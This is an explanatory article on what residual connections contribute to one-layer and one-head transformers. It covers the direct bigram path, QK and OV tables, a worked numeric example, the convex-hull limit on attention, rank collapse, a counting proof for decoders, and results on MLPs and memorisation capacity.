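# What Residual Connections Add to One-Layer and One-Head Transformers

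## How a one-layer transformer works, with and without the residual connection

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and, at each position, scores every token that might come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its network is a stack of layers, and it adds the input of each component in a layer to that component's output before passing the sum on. This addition is called the residual connection, or skip connection.

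The smallest transformers have a single layer, and some have only a single attention head, the unit that lets one position use information from others. Researchers study models of this size because they can write out everything such a model computes. The residual connection lets a token's own vector reach the prediction without passing through attention. Attention can also carry that vector, so it isn't obvious how much a one-layer model would lose without the residual connection.

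### From tokens to scores

A model stores a list of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its fixed vocabulary. These embeddings are the columns of a matrix $W_E$. The vector $t_i$ has a 1 in the place belonging to the token at position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, so $W_E t_i$ is that token's embedding. Training sets the numbers in $W_E$ and in all the other matrices below.

The embedding of "fish" is the same at every position, and attention doesn't account for token order by itself, so the model needs another source of information about position. In the simplest scheme described in *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model learns one vector for each position, called a positional embedding, and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. The input to the layer at position $i$ is $x_i = W_E t_i + p_i$.

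An attention head multiplies each $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get three vectors, usually shorter ones:

- the query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which the head uses when position $i$ is the one whose output it is computing;
- the key, $k_i = W_K x_i$, which the head compares with the queries of other positions and of position $i$ itself;
- the value, $v_i = W_V x_i$, which is the content the head passes along.

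To compute the output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with every key it can see and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

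The weights are all positive and sum to one. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and therefore its weight to zero. Without the mask, a model being trained to predict the next token could attend to that token. Position $i$ is not masked, so a head can attend to the current token, which is the token at the position whose output the head is computing.

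Most transformers follow attention with an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the final vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

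Real models also rescale their vectors at several points, an operation called layer normalization. The formulas here leave it out, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). That paper folds most of the operation into the neighbouring matrices.

### The output of one head

The head averages the value vectors with its attention weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to length $d$. Without a residual connection, the output at position $i$ is

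$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

and with one it is

$$x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j.$$

The two vectors can be added only if they have the same length, so Vaswani and colleagues gave every component in their network an output of 512 numbers. When a layer has several heads, each head adds its own term to the sum, and $x_i$ still appears once.

A block with an MLP has a second residual connection, around the MLP. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) write out both connections for a one-layer, one-head model in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*. If $z_i$ is the vector after attention and the first addition, the block's final output is $h_i = z_i + \text{MLP}(z_i)$. The second connection starts from $z_i$, so it can't restore anything lost in attention. If a model has the second connection but not the first, that connection carries forward only the head's output. From here on,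 "residual connection" means the one around attention unless otherwise stated.

Mahajne and Moldwin's model is small enough to show that the two terms of $z_i$ have different roles. They trained it on sequences of digits and plus signs in which the token after each "+" must be the most recent even number. Each of its vectors has two numbers, so it is a point on a plane, and every point corresponds to a prediction. At every position, the embedding of "+" falls in a region where the model predicts some even number with confidence. The embedding can't determine which even number is correct, because "+" is the same token whatever came before it. The head then attends to the latest even number, and its output shifts the point into the region for that number. For the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the last point lands in the region for 6, the correct answer. They analysed only one trained model, so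 another run might arrange its plane differently.

### Splitting the model into paths

An attention-only model, one with no MLP, allows a more exact separation. Elhage and colleagues start from the fact that every step in such a model except the softmax is a matrix multiplication or an addition. Multiplying out the whole expression turns the model into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. Leave positions aside for the moment, so that $x_j = W_E t_j$, and apply $W_U$ to the formula with the residual connection:

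$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the token embedding through the residual connection to the output and skips attention. There is one other term for each head $h$. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could treat the residual connection as another head, an "identity" head in which each position attends only to itself and passes its vector on unchanged. They keep it separate because it behaves differently from real heads.

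For a fixed set of weights, taking out the residual connection deletes the first term and leaves all the others exactly as they were. This is peculiar to models with one layer. The head computes its queries, keys and values from the embeddings, before the addition happens, so no attention weight changes. In a deeper model the second layer would receive different inputs and its attention would change too. (Training a one-layer model from scratch without the connection is another matter, since the head's matrices could then come out differently.)

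The direct path contributes $W_U W_E t_i$ at position $i$, which is the column of $W_U W_E$ for the current token. The direct path is therefore a bigram table, which scores each possible next token based only on the current token. A model with no attention layer consists of this table alone, so it can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues give "Obama" after "Barack" as an example of the kind of fact the direct path often holds in larger models.

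The bigram table is compressed, because the matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary but its rank is at most $d$, which is usually far smaller than the vocabulary size. Many models also use the transposed embedding matrix as the unembedding, which is called weight tying. In an attention-only model, this makes the table symmetric, so the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama".

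Positional embeddings complicate this slightly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) writes out a model with one layer and one head that adds learned positional embeddings to its input. The direct path in that model contributes $W_U(W_E t_i + p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the position vector, so its scores depend on the current token and its position but not on any other token. In the models Elhage and colleagues trained, position enters only the queries and keys, so the direct path remains a pure bigram table. The same is true of rotary embeddings, a popular method that encodes position by rotating queries and keys. *RoVE* (2026) gives the one-layer expansion for that case, with the direct path again equal to $W_U W_E$.

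In a trained model the direct path need not match the real bigram frequencies, because training optimizes only the sum of all the paths. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer model with an MLP. After ACETYLCHOLIN, whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths (direct, attention, MLP) ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks "Mrs" first. "E" wins because it is the only continuation to which all three paths give a fairly high score. Ignoring position, the largest table entry for "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The paper attributes entries like this to the compression of a 4,096-token vocabulary into vectors of 256 numbers.

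### The QK and OV tables

The head terms also reduce to tables indexed by tokens. Each head has two.

The QK table holds the attention score for each pair of current and attended tokens. Its entries come from the matrix $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, with a row for each current token and a column for each attended one. Softmax turns the relevant entries of one row into attention weights. The OV table is the matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ from the expansion above, and it shows how much each attended token changes the logit of each possible next token. If the head gives a token a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.3 times that token's column of the OV table to the logits.

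The current token has a special role in the first table, where it helps determine the attention weights, but not in the second. Once the weights are set, an attended token has the same effect per unit of weight whichever token attended to it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity in an attention-only layer is in computing the attention weights.

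With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, although the matrices that generate the tables are far smaller. Elhage and colleagues interpret the two tables together as a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the score of a possible next token C.

### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of three words, "ham", "eggs" and "with", and vectors of two numbers. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "ham", (0, 1) for "eggs" and (−1, −1) for "with". The unembedding rows are (−1, 0) for "ham", (0, −2) for "eggs" and (2, 1) for "with". The model has one attention head, no MLP and no positional embedding. Its input is "ham eggs with", and it scores each word in the vocabulary as a possible next word.

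Suppose $W_K$ leaves vectors unchanged, so each key equals its embedding, and $W_Q$ turns "with" into the query (0.732, −0.366), which already includes the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The query's dot products with the keys are 0.732 for "ham", −0.366 for "eggs" and −0.366 for "with" itself. Their exponentials are 2.08, 0.69 and 0.69, which sum to about 3.47, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

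Next come the values. Let $W_V$ multiply the first number of a vector by −2 and the second by −1, and let $W_O$ change nothing. The value vectors are (−2, 0) for "ham", (0, −1) for "eggs" and (2, 1) for "with". Their weighted average is

$$0.6\,(-2, 0) + 0.2\,(0, -1) + 0.2\,(2, 1) = (-0.8,\ 0).$$

Without a residual connection, this vector is the output. Its dot products with the unembedding rows give logits of 0.8 for "ham", 0 for "eggs" and −1.6 for "with". With the connection, the model first adds the embedding of "with", which gives (−1.8, −1), and the logits become 1.8, 2 and −4.6.

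The same numbers come out of the tables:

| Contribution to the logit of | "ham" | "eggs" | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV table, attended token "ham" (weight 0.6) | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| OV table, attended token "eggs" (weight 0.2) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| OV table, attended token "with" (weight 0.2) | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| **Total without residual connection** | 0.8 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Direct path, current token "with" | 1 | 2 | −3 |
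| **Total with residual connection** | 1.8 | 2 | −4.6 |

The head mostly copies, so attending to a word raises that word's logit. It puts most of its weight on "ham", so the model without the residual connection predicts "ham" with a probability of 65%, against 29% for "eggs" and 6% for "with". The direct path adds the bigram table's entries for "with", which tends to be followed by "eggs" and almost never by another "with". This changes the prediction to "eggs", with a probability of 55%, against 45% for "ham" and about 0.1% for "with".

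Swapping the first two words, to give "eggs ham with", would change none of these figures. The example has no positional embeddings, so the head would attend to the same three tokens with the same scores.

### How the current token acts without the connection

Without the residual connection, the table has no row for the direct path, but the current token can still affect the output by two routes.

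One is the current token's query, which sets the attention weights and so decides in what proportions the head mixes the value vectors. If the query for "with" were zero in the example, all three scores would be equal, and so would the weights. The three value vectors sum to zero, so every logit would be zero and the model would give every token the same probability. But the query can only change the proportions of the mixture, since the head's output is always a weighted average of the value vectors available to it.

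A trained head may hardly use this route. Gross and colleagues trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers. They found that the score for each attended number rose with its size and was nearly the same for every current token. This makes sense for that task, because which number is largest doesn't depend on which comes last.

The other route is the current token's own value vector, which reaches the output if the head attends to its own position. The current token's vector therefore contributes $A_{ii} W_O W_V x_i$ without the residual connection and $x_i + A_{ii} W_O W_V x_i$ with it. The token's key also helps determine the attention weight $A_{ii}$. At the first position of a sequence, the head can attend only to the current token, so $A_{ii}$ is exactly 1 and the output depends on that token alone. In the worked example, $A_{ii}$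 is 0.2, and this route adds 1.0 to the logit of "with" and subtracts 0.4 from each of the others. The direct path for the same token lowers the logit of "with" by 3.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a deep model whose positions can also see later tokens. They split the output of each attention block into a part from the token itself and a part from its context, and compared the lengths of the two. The token's own part averaged about 15% of the total with attention alone and about 78% with the residual connection included. Their method treats the attention weights as fixed, so any influence the token has through its query counts towards the context. BERT was also trained with the residual connection, so training put little pressure on its heads to carry the current token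 themselves.

Attention heads still carry some information about the current token when there is a residual connection. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) examined a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that its heads give relatively high weight to their own position, and that their output tends to point in the same direction as the current token's value vector. Zhai then trained models in which each head subtracts the part of its output that lies along that direction. Average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 0.26 points for the smallest model and 1.36 for the largest. Zhai argues that the residual connection already delivers this information, so a head that repeats it wastes capacity. This reason does not apply to a layer without the connection, where only the head's output can carry the current token's vector.

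## The view that the residual connection does work no head can do

On one view, the residual connection does things that no attention head can do, so it is more than a convenient route for the current token's vector. The case for this view rests on three results: a limit on where a head's output can lie, a bound on how far one layer's outputs can differ from each other, and a proof that one kind of decoder cannot count without the connection. The limit holds for every softmax head, but the bound and the proof depend on assumptions that many one-layer models don't meet.

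### The convex hull limit

A head's output is always a weighted average of the value vectors it can attend to. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, point out that this average cannot leave the convex hull of those vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two vectors is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle.

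Often a head can't reach the whole hull either. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that a head can reach all of it if, for each possible pattern of scores, some query produces that pattern. A query has only $d_k$ numbers, so this condition fails once the head sees more than $d_k + 1$ tokens. When a layer has several heads, its attention output is the sum of one point from each head's hull.

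In an attention-only model, the limit has a direct meaning for predictions. Call an attended token's column of the OV table its votes, and write $s_j(C)$ for the vote of the token at position $j$ for output $C$. Without a residual connection, the logits at position $i$ satisfy

$$\text{logit}_i(C) - \text{logit}_i(D) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\big[s_j(C) - s_j(D)\big].$$

If C's score is at least as high as D's for every visible token, no term in this sum is negative, so C's score in the output is also at least as high as D's. This holds for any query and key matrices.

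The winning output need not be the one that any single token scores highest, though. Suppose two visible tokens have scores (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) for three possible outputs. With equal attention weights, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so the third output wins although it has neither token's highest score. It wins whenever the first token's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. If its score were 0.4 for both tokens instead, no weights could make it win, because one of the other two outputs would always average at least 0.5.

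With the residual connection, the output is $x_i$ plus a point in the hull. Adding $x_i$, which depends on the current token, shifts the hull without changing its shape. In logits, the shift is the current token's column of the bigram table, and it can change which of two next tokens has the higher logit, even when every visible token contributes more to the same one.

A small task shows what one head gains from the residual connection. A model reads two letters, each "a" or "b", and must output D if the sequence is "a b" and C otherwise. This is a skip-trigram, in which an earlier "a" and a current "b" raise the score of D. Suppose that position affects only the queries and keys, as in the models Elhage and colleagues trained.

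Without the residual connection, one head can't favour C for "a a" and "b b" but not for "a b". In "a a", both value vectors are the same, so the output is the value vector of "a", which must favour C. The value vector of "b" must also favour C for the model to get "b b" right. The output for "a b" is a mixture of these two vectors, so it favours C as well.

With the residual connection, the head doesn't need to attend selectively. Suppose it attends equally to both positions, the votes of "a" favour D over C by 3, and the votes of "b" are neutral. The direct path lowers D relative to C by 4 if the current token is "a" and by 1 if it is "b".

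| Sequence | Head | Direct path | Total (D minus C) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 3 | −4 | −1 | C |
| b b | 0 | −1 | −1 | C |
| b a | 1.5 | −4 | −2.5 | C |
| a b | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | D |

A second head could replace the connection here. One head would attend to the letter that differs from the current one, if there is one, and the other would attend to the current letter. This fits Elhage and colleagues' description of the connection as an extra "identity" head. So the example shows that the connection does work a *single* head can't do.

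A single head cannot solve some tasks even with the residual connection. Richter and Wattenhofer prove that no weighted average of two binary inputs can equal their exclusive or, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. When both inputs are 1, every average of them is 1, but the correct answer is 0. The version of this task with letters requires D for both "a b" and "b a". The sequences "a b" and "b b" end in the same letter, so the residual connection shifts their scores equally, and only the head can distinguish them. It can give "a b" the higher score for D only if attending to "a" adds more to that score than attending to "b" does. Giving "b a" a higher score for D than "a a" requires the opposite. Two heads can solve this task without a residual connection if one attends to "a" wherever it is present, the other attends to "b", and D gets the highest score only when both letters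 are present.

The hull limit also rules out subtraction. *Temporal Operator Attention* (2026) proves that a head whose values are a single coordinate of its input can't apply a fixed mixing rule with negative weights, such as "current value minus previous value", to all inputs. In the proof, as the inputs shrink towards zero, the scores shrink faster than the values, so the attention weights become nearly equal. This leaves the plain average as the only possible fixed rule.

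The residual connection makes one kind of subtraction possible. If $W_O W_V$ reverses the sign of every vector, the layer's output is

$$x_i - \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j,$$

the difference between the current token's vector and an average of what the head sees. But the head still can't subtract one earlier token from another, since their weights all have the same sign. *ZeroS* (2026) removes this restriction by changing the head itself: it subtracts the uniform weight $1/t$ from each of the $t$ softmax weights, so that they sum to zero and some are negative.

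Some evidence suggests that the limit matters in practice even with the residual connection. Richter and Wattenhofer trained more than 25,000 models on synthetic tasks, such as finding the smallest number in a sequence. The softmax transformers had residual connections, but they learned over a narrower range of training settings than models that replaced softmax with normalization and allowed negative attention weights. The softmax models improved with more heads on a version of the task in which one position had to collect all the information.

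### How far apart one layer can keep its outputs

The hull limit concerns the output at one position. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) study how much the outputs at different positions can differ. They put the token vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$, find the single vector that comes closest to $X$ when repeated in every row, and subtract it from every row. They call the remainder, $\text{res}(X)$, the "residual", but it is not the residual connection. It is zero exactly when all the rows of $X$ are identical.

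Their lemma for one head without a residual connection is

$$\|\text{res}(\text{SA}(X))\| \;\le\; \frac{4\,\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_V\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;\|\text{res}(X)\|^3,$$

where $\text{SA}(X)$ is the head's output, $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and the bars stand for measures of a matrix's size. The difference between the output rows is at most a constant times the cube of the difference between the input rows.

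The cube comes from multiplying three deviations. If we write each input as $x_i = c + r_i$, a common vector plus a deviation, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ splits into four parts. Two of them are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. A third depends on $j$ but not on $i$, so it affects the attention weights at every position equally. Only the fourth part, which multiplies $r_i$ by $r_j$, makes two positions attend differently, and it supplies two of the deviations. The third comes from the values, because if all the value vectors were the same, every average of them would be the same too, whatever the weights.

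The constant 4 isn't safe. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) found that the proof needs an unstated assumption, that certain differences between scores are at most 1, which Dong and colleagues confirmed. It also gives a counterexample to a later step. The cubic dependence survives, because the three factors give a similar bound directly. Softmax weights change in total by no more than the largest change in any score. So if no deviation is longer than $\rho$, the weighted averages of the values at any two positions differ by at most

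$$\frac{2\,\|W_Q^\top W_K\|\,\|W_V\|\,\rho^3}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

This bound is useful only if it is tighter than the hull limit, which already caps the difference at $2\|W_V\|\rho$. It is tighter when $\|W_Q^\top W_K\|\rho^2/\sqrt{d_k}$ is below 1, which means that the part of each score that depends on the current token is also below 1. The bound therefore helps for a head that attends to much the same tokens from every position. The heads that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number come close to this, since their scores barely depend on the current token. For a head that attends sharply to different tokens from different positions, the bound adds nothing to the hull limit.

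The lemma also assumes that every position can attend to every other, which is false under a causal mask. Suppose $W_Q$ is zero, so that the head attends equally to all the positions available to it. Its average is $v_1$ at position 1 and $(v_1 + v_2)/2$ at position 2. These generally differ, although the bound implies that they are equal. In next-token models, the argument still applies to the last positions of "a b" and "b a", which have the same value vectors available if the values don't depend on position.

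The result is much stronger for stacked layers. If the constant is $c$ in every layer and the input rows differ by $r$, then after $L$ layers the difference is at most

$$c^{(3^L - 1)/2}\; r^{3^L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. With $r = 2$, it is 8 after one layer and 512 after two, so it rules nothing out. The bound shrinks exactly when $c r^2 < 1$. Dong and colleagues call the shrinkage "rank collapse" because a matrix with identical rows has rank at most one.

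A residual connection adds $x_i$ back at each position, so even if the head's outputs are all identical, the sums still differ by exactly as much as the inputs did. Dong and colleagues prove only that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the difference doesn't shrink at any depth. Their example sets all the value matrices to zero, so attention contributes nothing. The connection doesn't preserve the difference for every setting, since a head that attends only to the current token and outputs $-x_i$ would cancel $x_i$ completely. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) finds that adding the connection preserves rank in typical cases but not in all, and cites a result that the connection prevents collapse only in combination with large weights.

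Experiments on deep models also show that the connection matters. When Dong and colleagues removed it from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors at different positions quickly became nearly identical. They did not retrain the models, so the MLPs received inputs unlike any from training, and the researchers expected retraining to slow the collapse. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a test that multiplied the connection in a trained ALBERT model by different factors. The vectors collapsed only when the factor was in a narrow band around zero, and negative factors outside that band prevented collapse as well as positive ones. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) proves that attention layers can also avoid this collapse without the connection if they have an added hidden state.

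The most informative experiment for one-layer models comes from Dong and colleagues, who trained a single layer to move two points along two arcs of a circle, one step at a time. Without a residual connection or an MLP, the layer still learned to predict the next step almost perfectly. The two points stayed distinct after a single pass and converged only when the experimenters repeatedly fed the layer's predictions back into it. At a width of 128, even this convergence was hard to see.

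### A decoder that cannot count

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, prove that removing one particular residual connection makes some computations impossible. Their transformer has two parts, as in the original design for translation. An encoder turns the $n$ input tokens into vectors, and a decoder produces the output one step at a time. At step $t$, the decoder first attends to its own earlier outputs, which gives a vector $p_t$ that holds the results of the computation so far. It then uses $p_t$ as a query to attend to the encoder's vectors:

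$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i + p_t$$

The $v_i$ are the encoder's value vectors and the $\alpha_i$ are attention weights. An MLP turns $a_t$ into the next output. Without the residual connection, the term $p_t$ disappears from the sum, and earlier results can affect $a_t$ only through the attention weights.

The proof assumes hard attention, which divides all the weight equally among the inputs with the highest score. The weights then depend only on which inputs those are. There are $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of $n$ inputs, so $a_t$ can take at most $2^n - 1$ different values, however long the decoder runs. The MLP is a fixed function, so it can't produce more different outputs than that.

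Bhattamishra and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the decoder receives a number $\Delta$ and must output 0, $\Delta$, $2\Delta$ and so on up to 1. If $\Delta$ is 0.01 and the input has two extra symbols, such as start and end markers, the decoder needs 101 different outputs, but $a_t$ has at most 7 values. So without the residual connection, the decoder is not Turing complete, meaning it can't carry out every computation a general-purpose computer could, even with unlimited time and numerical precision. With the connection, $p_t$ can take any number of values, so this limit disappears.

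Most of this argument requires hard attention. Softmax weights vary continuously, so $a_t$ can take infinitely many values when there are two or more different value vectors, and counting them rules nothing out. The exception is a one-token input, where the attention weight is 1 under either kind of attention and $a_t$ is therefore the same at every step.

The paper's experiments include a task close to this exception. The authors trained models with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head per attention block to read a number and output the next five. They scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100:

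| Model | Copying a sentence | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| All residual connections | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| None around attention to the encoder | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| None around the decoder's self-attention | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The model without the connection around its attention to the encoder produced 27 five times when given 42. It could still copy, because each word of a copy depends on the input and the position but not on earlier results. Translation needs both abilities, and removing this connection lowered the score from 32.9 to 24.1 for German to English and from 28.8 to 21.8 for English to Vietnamese.

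The last row of the table limits what we can conclude about other one-layer models. When a decoder attends to the encoder, its own current vector isn't among the value vectors, so no attention weight can recover it. In self-attention, the current vector is one of the value vectors, so a head can replace the connection by attending to its own position. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that the connection around self-attention isn't needed for Turing completeness. The models in the previous section have only self-attention, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

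### What an MLP can repair

The main reply to the hull limit is that it constrains only attention, while most transformers process the head's output further. Saad Saoud (2026) notes in *Settling* that later nonlinear layers can map points inside the hull to a set of outputs that isn't convex, and warns against extending the limit to whole transformers.

The exclusive-or task shows how little it takes. Let the value of "a" be 1 and that of "b" be 0, and let the head attend equally to both letters. Its output $z$ is 1 for "a a", 0 for "b b" and 0.5 for the two mixed sequences. An MLP with two units can then compute

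$$2\max(0, z) - 4\max(0, z - 0.5),$$

which is 1 for the mixed sequences and 0 for the others. The answer for a mixed sequence no longer lies between the answers for "a a" and "b b", and the model has used one head and no residual connection around it. In an attention-only model there is no such step, and the hull limit applies in full.

An MLP can also counteract contraction by stretching small differences between positions. Dong and colleagues include this in their bound by multiplying each layer's constant by the largest factor by which the MLP can increase the distance between two vectors. A larger factor slows the collapse but also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input.

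An MLP processes each position on its own and returns equal outputs for equal inputs, so it cannot separate two identical vectors. The reply therefore doesn't help the decoder that cannot count. That decoder already has an MLP after its attention to the encoder, but with a single input token the MLP receives the same vector at every step.

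## The view that a single layer loses little without it

On one view, a one-layer model could manage without the residual connection around attention despite these limits. In a deep model, later layers need the connection to read anything that an earlier layer's attention has dropped, but in a one-layer model the current token's vector only has to get through one attention block. If a head can carry that vector through, or if the task needs the current token only to decide where to attend, the model loses little without the connection. The strongest evidence for this view is a set of small hand-built models that look up values without error, using one head and no residual connection.

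### Imitating the connection

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study how few layers a transformer needs to simulate a finite-state machine. They write that adding residual connections "changes very little from the viewpoint of representation", because a network without them can imitate them in two ways.

One way is an extra attention head that copies the current token. Its matrix $W_O W_V$ is the identity, and it puts almost all its weight on its own position. Suppose position embeddings make the score for its own position higher than every other score by at least $g$. Then

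$$A_{ii} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (i-1)\,e^{-g}},$$

which is over 99.5% for 100 visible positions and $g = 10$. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the copy is never perfect, and the gap needed for a given accuracy grows with the length of the context.

The copying head also has to be wide. The rank of $W_O W_V$ is at most the length of the value vectors, so Liu and colleagues require a head as wide as the embedding. Most models split their width among their heads, so copying a whole vector in the original transformer would have occupied all eight of its 64-wide heads. An attention-only model may need less width, since it only has to reproduce the bigram table $W_U W_E$, and a head as wide as the rank of that table is enough. A model with many heads can use some of them for copying, but a model with one head would need that head to copy the current token and read the others at the same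 time.

The other way uses the MLP. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and any number $x$ equals $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, so two extra hidden units per coordinate let a ReLU MLP pass a vector through unchanged. This replaces only the connection around the MLP, and that connection can't restore a current token that attention has lost.

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) ask a stricter question in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* They look for an MLP with the same number of hidden units, and no connection, that computes the same function:

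$$x + W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}x) = V_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(V_{\text{up}}x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Neither MLP has bias terms, and each has at least $d$ hidden units.

The answer is sometimes yes for ReLU. If the original MLP computes $-\max(0, x)$ in each coordinate, then adding $x$ gives $x - \max(0, x)$, which is the same as $-\max(0, -x)$. The new MLP has the same units with the signs of their inputs flipped. This works because $\max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2$, so flipping the sign of $z$ changes only the linear part. In general, provided that no two units have parallel input weights and none has zero weights, an MLP can absorb its connection exactly when some group $S$ of its units satisfies

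$$W_{\text{down}}[:,S]\; W_{\text{up}}[S,:] = -I.$$

This condition is a set of $d^2$ equations, which weights drawn at random satisfy with probability zero. The same condition applies to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) had already covered the ReLU case in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, which is mainly about removing the query matrix.

With the activation functions in many recent language models (squared ReLU and the gated functions ReGLU, SwiGLU and GeGLU), no setting of the weights lets an MLP without the residual connection reproduce one that has it. Near zero, the output of the MLP without the connection shrinks with the square of its input. An input around 0.001 gives an output of the order of 0.000001, which is too small to match the term $x$ that the connection adds. Mijoski and Karbevski extend this result to stacks of MLP blocks of any depth.

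These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who allow extra units. For almost all ReLU and GELU weights, $d$ is the smallest number of extra units that suffices, which adds a quarter to the $4d$ units of a typical MLP. Exact equality at every possible vector is also a demanding standard. Mijoski and Karbevski point out that two blocks can agree to any tolerance and still be different functions, and a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context processes only finitely many vectors. Their theorems are a good reason not to call the connection around the MLP redundant at equal width, but they don't apply to the connection around attention.

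### Memorising examples

Another argument compares how many examples a layer can memorise. In *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023) study one attention layer with $H$ heads and no MLP. Each example has $n$ context vectors, a query vector $e$ and a label $y$, which can be any list of $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers. In self-attention, $e$ is the current token's vector and is also one of the context vectors. They prove that a layer without a residual connection can output every label exactly if the number of examples is at most

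$$H\,(\min(n, d_k) - 1) + 1.$$

The theorem requires $n < d$. In the data, the context vectors within each example must be linearly independent, and so must any $n$ of the query vectors.

In the proof, the researchers first choose the attention weights. For each example, every head produces an average of the context vectors, and joining these averages gives one long row of numbers. The researchers show that some query and key matrices make the rows for all examples linearly independent. The output is a linear function of the row, so they can then find the value matrices by solving a system of linear equations, which has a solution for any labels.

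Mahdavi and colleagues extend the theorem to attention with a residual connection by changing the labels. In their construction, the output is the first $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers of the layer's final vector. The connection adds $e$ to that vector, which shifts each prediction by the first $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers of $e$. They subtract those numbers from the labels and apply the original theorem to the new labels. If the label is 5 and $e$ begins with 2, the heads have to produce 3, and the connection adds the other 2. The theorem holds for any labels, and changing them doesn't change the context or query vectors, so both assumptions still hold.

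The theorem guarantees the same number of examples with and without the connection, but that number is a lower bound, so the true capacities can differ. In one experiment with 32 context vectors and 100 possible classes, Mahdavi and colleagues found that a layer with four heads could learn about 550 examples, compared with a guaranteed 125, and one with eight heads could learn about 1,300, compared with a guaranteed 249.

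The connection also helps in a simple case where every example has the same single context vector and a query vector $e$ from outside the context. Without the connection, the layer's output never changes, as with the decoder that cannot count, so it can memorise only one label. With the connection, the output also contains a linear function of $e$, which can match $d$ different labels if the $d$ query vectors are linearly independent.

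For fixed attention weights, the residual connection adds at most $d$ new columns to the rows in the proof, so the linear equations can fit at most $d$ more arbitrary labels. When all examples share the same context, the researchers prove that the rows have rank at most $H(n-1)+1$ without the connection. With 20 heads, 32 context vectors and $d = 64$, this bound is 621, and the connection raises it to at most 685.

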